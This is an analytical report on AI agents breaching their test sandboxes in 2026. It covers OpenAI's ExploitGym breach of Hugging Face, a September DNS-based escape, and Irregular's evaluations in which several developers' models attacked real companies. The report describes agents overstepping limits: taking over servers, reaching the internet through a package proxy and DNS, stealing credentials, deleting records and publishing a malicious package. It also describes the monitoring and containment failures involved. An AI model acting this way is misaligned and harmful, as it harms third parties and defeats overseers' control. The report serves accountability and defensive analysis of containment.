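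OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. It has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, which suggests that this was unclear in July. Anyone asked to approve the restart should have asked whether ExploitGym needed a live package server. If it didn't, OpenAI could have disconnected the server from the internet and restarted the tests without finding every flaw in the server.

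### 8 to 20 July: the breach and its discovery

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, and the agent then got onto the internet through the package server instead. OpenAI's later report shows that the agent had broken through the container before it used the server, which complicates The Stack's claim in July that the design of the sandboxes had not been the problem.

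About 76 hours after the first outside connection, agents obtained secret information from Hugging Face's production systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers. Nobody at OpenAI knew about this at the time, so nobody there could decide how to respond. OpenAI reports no alert between 5 and 19 July, including from the refused connection on 9 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. By then, OpenAI had known for twelve days that its agents had taken over an internal server. A fuller review would have compared the dates of the attack with those of OpenAI's own hacking tests and checked the package server's records for traffic to Hugging Face.

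The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access. It flagged unusual use of identities linked to the package server, which resulted from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to find out. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, over five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had produced the alert.

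On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its records. OpenAI made the connection public the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended and 56 days after the package server was first used to reach the internet.

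OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The account of late May comes from OpenAI alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, covered only 26 June to 13 July.

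### Did the sandbox need a package server?

The package server was a caching proxy, which fetches files from elsewhere and keeps copies. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages. He would have had the agents send requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would then put the packages in a place the sandbox could read from but not write to. He also asked why OpenAI had not made outgoing traffic impossible, and mentioned data diodes, hardware devices that let information travel in only one direction.

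OpenAI said it had the server to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. Those are good reasons to prefer it to an open internet connection, but Keirstead was comparing it with a collection of packages that somebody has already approved and copied. OpenAI's reasons don't explain why the server had to fetch new packages from the internet during a hacking test.

His arrangement would have removed the route that agents used, and a read-only store would also have prevented the message board. But OpenAI runs many tests at once, and a person who had to approve each package could hold up all of them. Another agent could approve requests faster, but it would need internet access and would accept messages from the sandbox, so it could become another indirect path to the internet. Loading the packages before the test avoids both problems, though this is probably easier for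 a fixed set of hacking exercises than for general training.

OpenAI's response to the breach gives Keirstead's argument some support. The company first blocked the research environment's access to the package server, then removed the server from that environment. OpenAI found that it could do without the server there, although an emergency measure doesn't prove that the server had been unnecessary.

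OpenAI's technical report describes alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Keirstead therefore went too far when he said in July, before OpenAI published the report, that there appeared to have been no monitoring beyond a recording of what the models produced. His criticism was more accurate for the days after 8 July, when agents used the internet without setting off any alarm that OpenAI has reported.

### Where the reports of earlier warnings come from

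Soon after the breach, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received a warning that its training methods could lead to a hacking incident of this kind. The Stack and other outlets repeated the claim. According to the opening of the article, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, the Financial Times had spoken to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, and "some of the people" said that the warning followed earlier tests in which models had shown they could escape. The extract does not name the people, date the warning or mention a document.

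An unnamed person connected with OpenAI blamed the incident on underestimating the model's abilities and on poor security preparation, according to a summary by the Polish news agency PAP in Forsal.pl's *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia. Eksperci mówią o „sygnale ostrzegawczym”*. This opinion was given after the event and is not evidence that anyone warned the company beforehand.

The newspaper's claim that models had earlier escaped their sandboxes now has much better support. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that this happened in May. According to The Decoder, an anonymous employee also told TIME that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The claim that somebody warned OpenAI about its training methods still depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

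The evidence for a different warning is stronger. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in late September, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen messages describing the employees' concerns, but the employees themselves were its source for the statement that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously but needed to move faster.

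Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI links either man to the decision to let the June run continue or the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

The Financial Times described a warning about how OpenAI trained its models, while The New York Times described one about how it monitored them during tests. Acting on the emails could have made a large difference after 8 July, because OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of models' reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It might have made less difference on 27 June, when staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

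## OpenAI's new checks and the September 2026 incident

From 20 July OpenAI closed the routes its models had used to reach Hugging Face, moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and began reviewing each workload before it could restart. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet through a service that the new network controls did not block. OpenAI paused its most advanced training. It had teams of agents attack the research environment, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed the training on 1 October.

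### The July shutdown

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It initially cut off all outbound access from the research environment. It also deleted private links to the web cache and blocked the package server, which it later removed from the environment. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine.

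The company also shut down the research model behind most of the breach, along with its close relatives. Staff reported by 23 July that all of these models' workloads had stopped, but OpenAI then found another saved version of the model in use and shut it down on 29 July. Its list of what was running had been incomplete.

Restarting took longer than it had earlier in the month, when OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after taking the package server offline. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Each restart depended on conditions for the environment, the network, the model's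 instructions, monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests.

### Finished and unfinished measures in August

In its August report, OpenAI lists nearly all its new security measures under "Changes made", including some that it was still building. The wording of each entry is a better guide to which measures were in place.

| Measure | Status in late August 2026 |
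|---|---|
| Removal of the package server from the research environment | done |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | required |
| Ban on direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cache | in force |
| Two separate layers of network isolation for that work | in force |
| Limiting research clusters to approved destinations | under way |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | under way |
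| Extra sensors on host machines | under way |
| Automated security tests by OpenAI's own models | in development, with existing security teams doing the first assessments |
| Tools to halt every test of a given type | in development |
| Automatic stop when nobody answers an alert | in development |
| Rules on who may stop a run or approve a restart | in development |

OpenAI already required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

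One layer of network isolation is at the sandbox and the other is around the whole cluster of machines, so that a single failure is not enough to let traffic out. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a particular route. If the failures are independent, both layers miss it 1 time in 10,000. But if both sets of rules allow a service that everyone considers harmless, they fail together, and the chance is about 1 in 100. The second layer therefore adds much more protection if somebody has checked that it doesn't repeat the first layer's exceptions.

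### Testing the boundary again and again

OpenAI concluded from the breach that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the live internet". OpenAI points out that people make mistakes, that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine into a gap over days or weeks, and that someone may alter a system without realising that security depends on it. It wants its own models to keep trying to break the invariants. Anthropic also asks evaluators to let a model attack its sandbox, but as a check before testing begins.

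OpenAI has not published a step-by-step procedure. In a useful repeated test, testers could start a fresh sandbox with the same settings as a real run. A program or agent inside it would try to contact an outside server that the testers control, first directly and then through every service the sandbox is allowed to use. The testers would check the server's records, because a request can get out even when no answer comes back. They would also check whether the attempt raised an alert and whether the person who received it could stop the run. If any request had reached the server, they would halt the affected work, close the route and run the test again.

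If a change opens a path out of the test environment at a random moment and the team tests once a week, the path stays open for three and a half days on average. In July, agents found a new route within about a day of the restart, so a weekly test would usually have been too late. Trying a fixed list of connections takes few enough resources to do after every change, but it covers only routes that somebody has thought of. Using agents to search for new routes takes more resources but can find ones that aren't on the list, so it makes sense to do both.

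### Restarting the largest training run

OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The preparations included stronger isolation and network controls, wider monitoring, and stricter standards for how the model behaves during training. OpenAI says it red-teamed its research environments during the two-week pause, but it has not published the results or said what an environment had to pass before the large run could restart.

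OpenAI did publish a test of the models' own restraint, which gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging about Astra, but the run that restarted on 28 August was for later versions, and further training can change a model's behaviour. In September, OpenAI decided not to release one later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse at staying within its authorisation and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Good behaviour by one version therefore doesn't justify relaxing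 the sandbox for the next.

### 20 September: an agent reaches a chatbot

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run was trying to identify who had published a blog post. It was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web. The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried to query other search engines directly, but those requests failed. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account at length.

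The agent sent questions to the chatbot through the environment's DNS service, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The service could reach the public internet, and OpenAI had not filtered it strictly enough. After a test question about the capital of France worked, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get fuller access to the web. The agent never got the person's name this way, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

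OpenAI later attributed the access to a configuration error. The agent used a connection that OpenAI had left available, rather than escaping from a secure sandbox as Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. The connection was an indirect path of the same general kind as the package server.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the activity about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the teams on call should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If this alert had that priority, they missed the deadline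 by about two hours.

### Did the July changes fail or had they not reached this run?

The July work had covered this part of the research environment, and several of the new protections applied to the run. The agent had only stored web pages to work from, the proxy blocked its direct request, and the monitoring worked. OpenAI had also written a safety case, a reasoned argument that the run was acceptably safe. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

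It is unclear from the accounts of OpenAI's report whether the run had both layers of network isolation. OpenAI had promised them for high-risk and untrusted work, and a search exercise may not have counted as either. After the incident, the company added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. If both isolation layers were already in place on 20 September, neither was blocking this route. Otherwise, OpenAI ran one of its most capable models without a protection it had described a month earlier.

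Either way, the incident suggests flaws in how OpenAI carried out its network changes. The company had written in August that shared services could provide indirect routes to the internet, and a list of everything the sandbox could contact should have included the DNS service. The incident is weak evidence against the virtual machines, because the agent didn't need to break out of one. Removing the package server still made sense, since agents had taken it over twice.

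The incident also shows why it helps to check that a task works before giving it to a model. In its August report, OpenAI found that models probed their surroundings more often when tools or internet access failed, and the September agent began testing its network access after its searches had failed. ExploitGym had a similar problem. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

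### Would the new monitoring have caught the July breach?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face in July. The claim can't be tested directly, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached the estimate. It may have run the monitor on the agents' recorded reasoning, which would be decent evidence that the monitor detects that particular behaviour. But OpenAI had improved its detection of such behaviour after studying the breach, so a good result on the same records would be weaker evidence about the next incident. A replay also doesn't account for how busy staff would have been with other alerts.

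The September incident offers some evidence. Fifteen minutes is very quick compared with OpenAI's earlier cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later. If staff had received a warning a day before the July breach, they could have stopped the run in time even if they had taken two and a half hours to react.

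However, OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS, and the monitor had not rated all of them at the severity OpenAI expected. In some of these cases, the monitor treated the agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that the access had failed, although the agent's requests had already left the environment. OpenAI's estimate also covers only when an alert would have gone out, and an alert had not been enough on 27 June.

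### The pause and what the red team found

OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and red-teamed the system further. It limited DNS requests to a short list of permitted names and request types, and began adding detection for unusual DNS traffic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, who wondered whether the company would look for the root cause or patch the hole and restart as soon as possible.

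OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause it closed the original route and had teams of agents attack the research environment. OpenAI's researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made the test more demanding than an attack from scratch. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. With these they could escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be separated from.

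This was two months after the July changes and nearly five weeks after OpenAI judged the environment ready for its largest run. The findings are good evidence that the red-teaming worked, but they also mean the environment was much weaker than OpenAI believed when it restarted that run.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that installed every update and checked its software against public lists of known flaws would still have had the faulty version. This is a strong reason to test a sandbox by attacking it, as well as keeping its software up to date.

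OpenAI also said, according to The Tribune, that it had found no way out that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or that its monitoring would detect. OpenAI considers the protections sufficient, but accepts that future models may find other gaps. Outside confirmation is limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

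OpenAI's rules on internet access have become stricter since August, when some research workloads could still fetch live web pages if OpenAI approved each case. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still reviewing internet access during training. By 18 November it had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Network controls now cut the whole cluster off from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to get out. The infrastructure keeps the physical connections it needs to operate, so the cluster is not air-gapped, and its isolation still depends on software and settings that can change.

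### What a safety case would require, and who would judge it

On 29 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. It is useful for test environments largely because the developer has to write down what it is relying on. Someone can then try to disprove a claim such as "the agent cannot reach the internet", preferably before the run starts.

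The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's three-part proposal: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. For containment, OpenAI wants developers to use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could access, such as a web cache. Developers would have to complete a safety analysis before each attack. OpenAI also wants them to keep unalterable records of what agents did and check the training tasks for defects.

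A serious alert during a run should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. The automatic pause failed on 20 September, so developers would need to test it regularly too. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which work must stop. In August it had already promised thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, with different responses for containing a model immediately, correcting it during the run and correcting it before the next one.

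OpenAI is still working on a framework to turn the proposed practices into requirements. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The practices also apply only to reinforcement learning. The July breach happened during a test of a model's hacking ability, so a framework limited to training might not have covered it, although OpenAI's August security requirements do cover such tests. thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI really did all of it.

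For now, OpenAI would judge its own evidence. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to outside customers. Those reviews come between stages, so they do not decide whether a training run already under way may continue. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. That wording does not require either body to approve every run. The committee is more independent of the staff who want the training to go ahead, but OpenAI has not given an outside organisation the power to reject a safety case.

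OpenAI has since asked for standards that would also bind its competitors. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds that developers would have to meet before building more powerful systems, starting with how reliably they can monitor a model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. That disadvantage also affects who should judge a safety case, because a company that loses ground to its rivals each day it pauses has a reason to find its own evidence sufficient.

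## Irregular's test environment and the four companies that relied on it

OpenAI owned the package server that its models took over, so its staff could have inspected it at any time. Developers have less control when a third-party evaluator runs the tests. Irregular, an evaluator with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Between January and July 2026, machines in some of its hacking tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Models from all four companies got into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

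### How the tests came to have internet access

Before a model's release, Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more, usually on both the new model and another model for comparison. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the problem arose in one of its most sophisticated sets of tests, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Irregular sometimes provides controlled internet access in such tests because real attackers have it, but it says the access in this case was unintentional.

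Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but Irregular ran the machines and the network. Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular deliberately left the connection on while Anthropic believed it was off, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted it off and somebody set it wrongly.

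Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, which favours the second explanation. But Irregular plans to document the setup of each test more clearly "to prevent future misunderstandings", so the two companies may never have properly agreed on the settings. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the misunderstanding had left the environment connected and that the models had not escaped from it.

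The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous. A model that believed it had no internet access could assume that any system it reached was part of the exercise, and Anthropic had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. In July, Anthropic thought this explained most of what had happened. By September, after a longer assessment, it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had discounted good evidence that they were on the real internet.

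Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

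### What each developer disclosed

Anthropic found its first cases because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two days after that disclosure, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, identified three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Anthropic went public on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August, and Google later confirmed its own cases. It is less clear how Meta and Google learned of theirs.

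| Developer | Model | Made public in 2026 | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 July | Attacked a real company in four runs, copied user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | 30 July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
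| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | September | Broke into third-party systems in January |
| OpenAI | Not named | 4 August | Broke into a website and used credentials to operate it |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 August | Broke into a company and, according to one source, changed its internal systems |
| Google | Gemini | After Meta's disclosure | Broke into three companies in May |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious of its first three. In July it reported that the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the harm was worse than the first report suggested.

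The package that Mythos 5 published was available on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials this way and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. It had not identified or targeted the company when it published the package. A list of forbidden targets would not have protected the company, because nobody could have known to include it.

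Anthropic's research model stopped by itself once it identified the system it had entered as unrelated to the exercise. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued its attack in most cases, so the company now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations affected by the July cases, and neither had noticed anything.

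In OpenAI's case, the model broke into a real website through what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for that site. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, whose audit was still under way, had found no effect beyond the site's own data. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post mentions that model only in connection with a separate incident at AISI, so the identification is uncertain.

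Meta gave few details about its model's hack of another company during testing. A spokesperson attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Meta also said the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). An unnamed person quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* claimed that the model changed the company's internal systems.

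A letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about Meta's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual activity in real time, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta was responsible for how it authorised such tests, regardless of who had misconfigured the network.

In Google's case, the news report that Willison quotes says the three break-ins happened in a single test run by Irregular. At least one involved password guessing.

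### One scenario or several

Irregular traces the problem to one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. It says all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic made public on 30 July and "are not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario.

The two companies may partly be talking about different things. Irregular focuses on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. OpenAI reports the same kind of coincidence, and Irregular says the incident involved several of its customers, so one scenario could explain both cases.

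The other cases are much harder to explain by a company name that matched a real domain. Mythos 5 published its package after finding setup instructions that belonged to a second invented company and mentioned a package that did not exist. The research model searched the internet because it couldn't reach its intended target. Neither attack depended on a matching name. Google's cases don't fit well either. Irregular describes attacks on two real sites, the one with the matching domain and another with a similar name, but Gemini broke into three companies.

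Later statements have not resolved the disagreement. Anthropic's September assessment treats the incidents as separate, adds the one from January, and attributes all four to an internet connection left open by mistake in tests built by the same partner. This supports the view that several scenarios shared a network problem. Irregular does not appear to have explained how this fits with its statement about a single scenario. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four unrelated model failures.

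How much Irregular needed to repair depends on how many scenarios were faulty. If only one was, disabling it would be enough, and Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation. If several shared the fault, Irregular would have to check every test that used the same network settings. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. That would deal with the immediate danger in either case.

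### The fictional company with a real domain

Before Irregular uses an invented company name, it usually checks that no real company or website has the same name. In this case it missed a real domain, which it says was not widely known. It blames human error and doesn't explain what the check involved.

A web search can easily miss an obscure site. Checking domain records is more reliable, because a registered domain has a record even if few people visit the site. The checker still has to try the likely endings, such as .com and .org. The result can also go out of date, since anyone can register an available name the next day. Irregular now wants to recheck its names before each run.

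A safer option is to register the domain for the test, so nobody else can use it. Evaluators can also use an ending such as .test, which internet standards reserve so that no one can register a public site under it. But a model may infer from the ending that the company is invented, which makes the test less realistic.

Checking the fictional company's name was only a backup to blocking internet access. Without an internet connection, the model could not have reached the real company, whatever the fictional one was called. Even a perfect name check would not have prevented the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents while the connection was open. It might also have missed the site with a similar name, where a model found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

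The models often turned to the internet after something else went wrong. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target before it discovered the real company, and the research model could not reach its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Irregular says that it gave models the target's internal addresses and that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, but it does not mention unreachable targets. OpenAI's agent also began testing its network after its searches failed on 20 September. Developers therefore have good reason to confirm before a run that the machine can reach its intended target and can't reach anything outside.

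### Who was responsible for checking

In their public accounts, the companies do not say which of them was supposed to confirm that the connection was closed. Irregular was better placed to check because it controlled the network and knew how it had set up each test. But the developers chose to run their models without the usual filters, and Anthropic could have tested from inside the environment what it told its models about the network.

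None of the accounts describes either side testing the outside connection before the runs. A test of the affected machines should have found the connection if it was already open, so either nobody ran one, or somebody ran it on different machines or before a later change opened the connection. Anthropic comes close to admitting that nobody ran one, saying that "careful validation of all internet access paths" before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

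The developers also assigned responsibility differently. Meta attributed the mistake to Irregular. OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment and promised to review how it and its evaluators agree on isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions. Anthropic said that it and Irregular had both missed chances to catch the problem, and that it was planning its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It has since set requirements for partners that test its models without the usual safeguards.

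Anthropic's approach seems the most sensible for a pre-run check because checking twice takes very little effort. The evaluator could test its own network, and the developer could then repeat the test from inside the environment before switching off the model's filters.

The developer also needs a way to trace the damage when a check fails. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator could tell a customer months later which of its runs had used a faulty configuration.

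### Why trial runs were unlikely to reveal the problem

Running a test several times and watching what the model does is a poor way to find an open connection. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run, after hundreds of turns.

Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs are independent. The chance that 1,000 trial runs contain at least one incident is

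1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

More than nine times out of ten, the team would see no incident and might conclude that the sandbox was closed. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need n runs, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000.

The real rate is lower than 1 in 10,000, so the real number of runs would be higher. A thousand runs without an incident are decent evidence only against rates above about 3 in 1,000, 30 times Irregular's figure.

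The time required makes this even less practical. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If every trial run took 10 hours, 30,000 of them would take 300,000 hours. A team with 72 hours would have to keep more than 4,000 running at once, and would have no time left for the actual evaluation.

The average also doesn't show how incident rates differ between scenarios. If all the incidents came from one scenario that made up 1% of the simulations, for example, the rate within that scenario would be 1 in 100, and about 300 trial runs of it would give a 95% chance of seeing an incident. That is far more manageable, but the team would have to know beforehand which scenario to try.

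In its first search, Anthropic found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is consistent with Irregular's figure, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic does not say how many of those runs used the faulty environments. The rate in those environments alone may have been considerably higher.

A connectivity test works much better because it detects the open connection whether or not a model misuses it. The break-ins were rare, but if the connection was open in every run of an affected test, a short program could have reached an outside server on its first attempt. The test takes seconds, so the 48–72 hour turnaround is a poor reason to skip it.

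Testers would have to run the program on each type of machine and again whenever the settings change. Anthropic says the misconfiguration gave internet access to the machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation. A test from the model's starting machine could miss a connection on another machine that the model is meant to break into. Irregular varies the parameters between experiments, so one successful test does not cover every version.

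The short turnaround better explains why the break-ins weren't noticed afterwards. Irregular points out that its logs are enormous and full of attacks, because the models are supposed to attack the simulated systems. Monitoring software flags much of this legitimate activity, and a person then has to work out which attack went outside the simulation.

But an evaluator can notice that a supposedly isolated machine has contacted a public address without judging whether an attack is legitimate. Any such connection should trigger an alert. Irregular's difficulty would be more serious in tests that deliberately allow internet access, where ordinary outside traffic and attacks on outsiders use the same connection.

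### Anthropic's two searches of old transcripts

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used AI agents to look for the relevant transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, and found the January incident among them.

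The incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search was incomplete, which was hard to notice because a review of 141,006 runs sounds thorough. That count doesn't show how many relevant runs the agents missed. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in July, when it shut down its research models but left one saved version off its list.

Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, along with training exercises, the logs of secondary agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%). Claude reviewed those in a second scan. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents and no others of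 similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure how reliable the scan is. A scan that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Transcripts also contain only what the model wrote and what its tools returned. A separate log of network connections would show traffic that left no clear trace in the text, and searching it for public addresses would be easier than searching millions of pages of model output.

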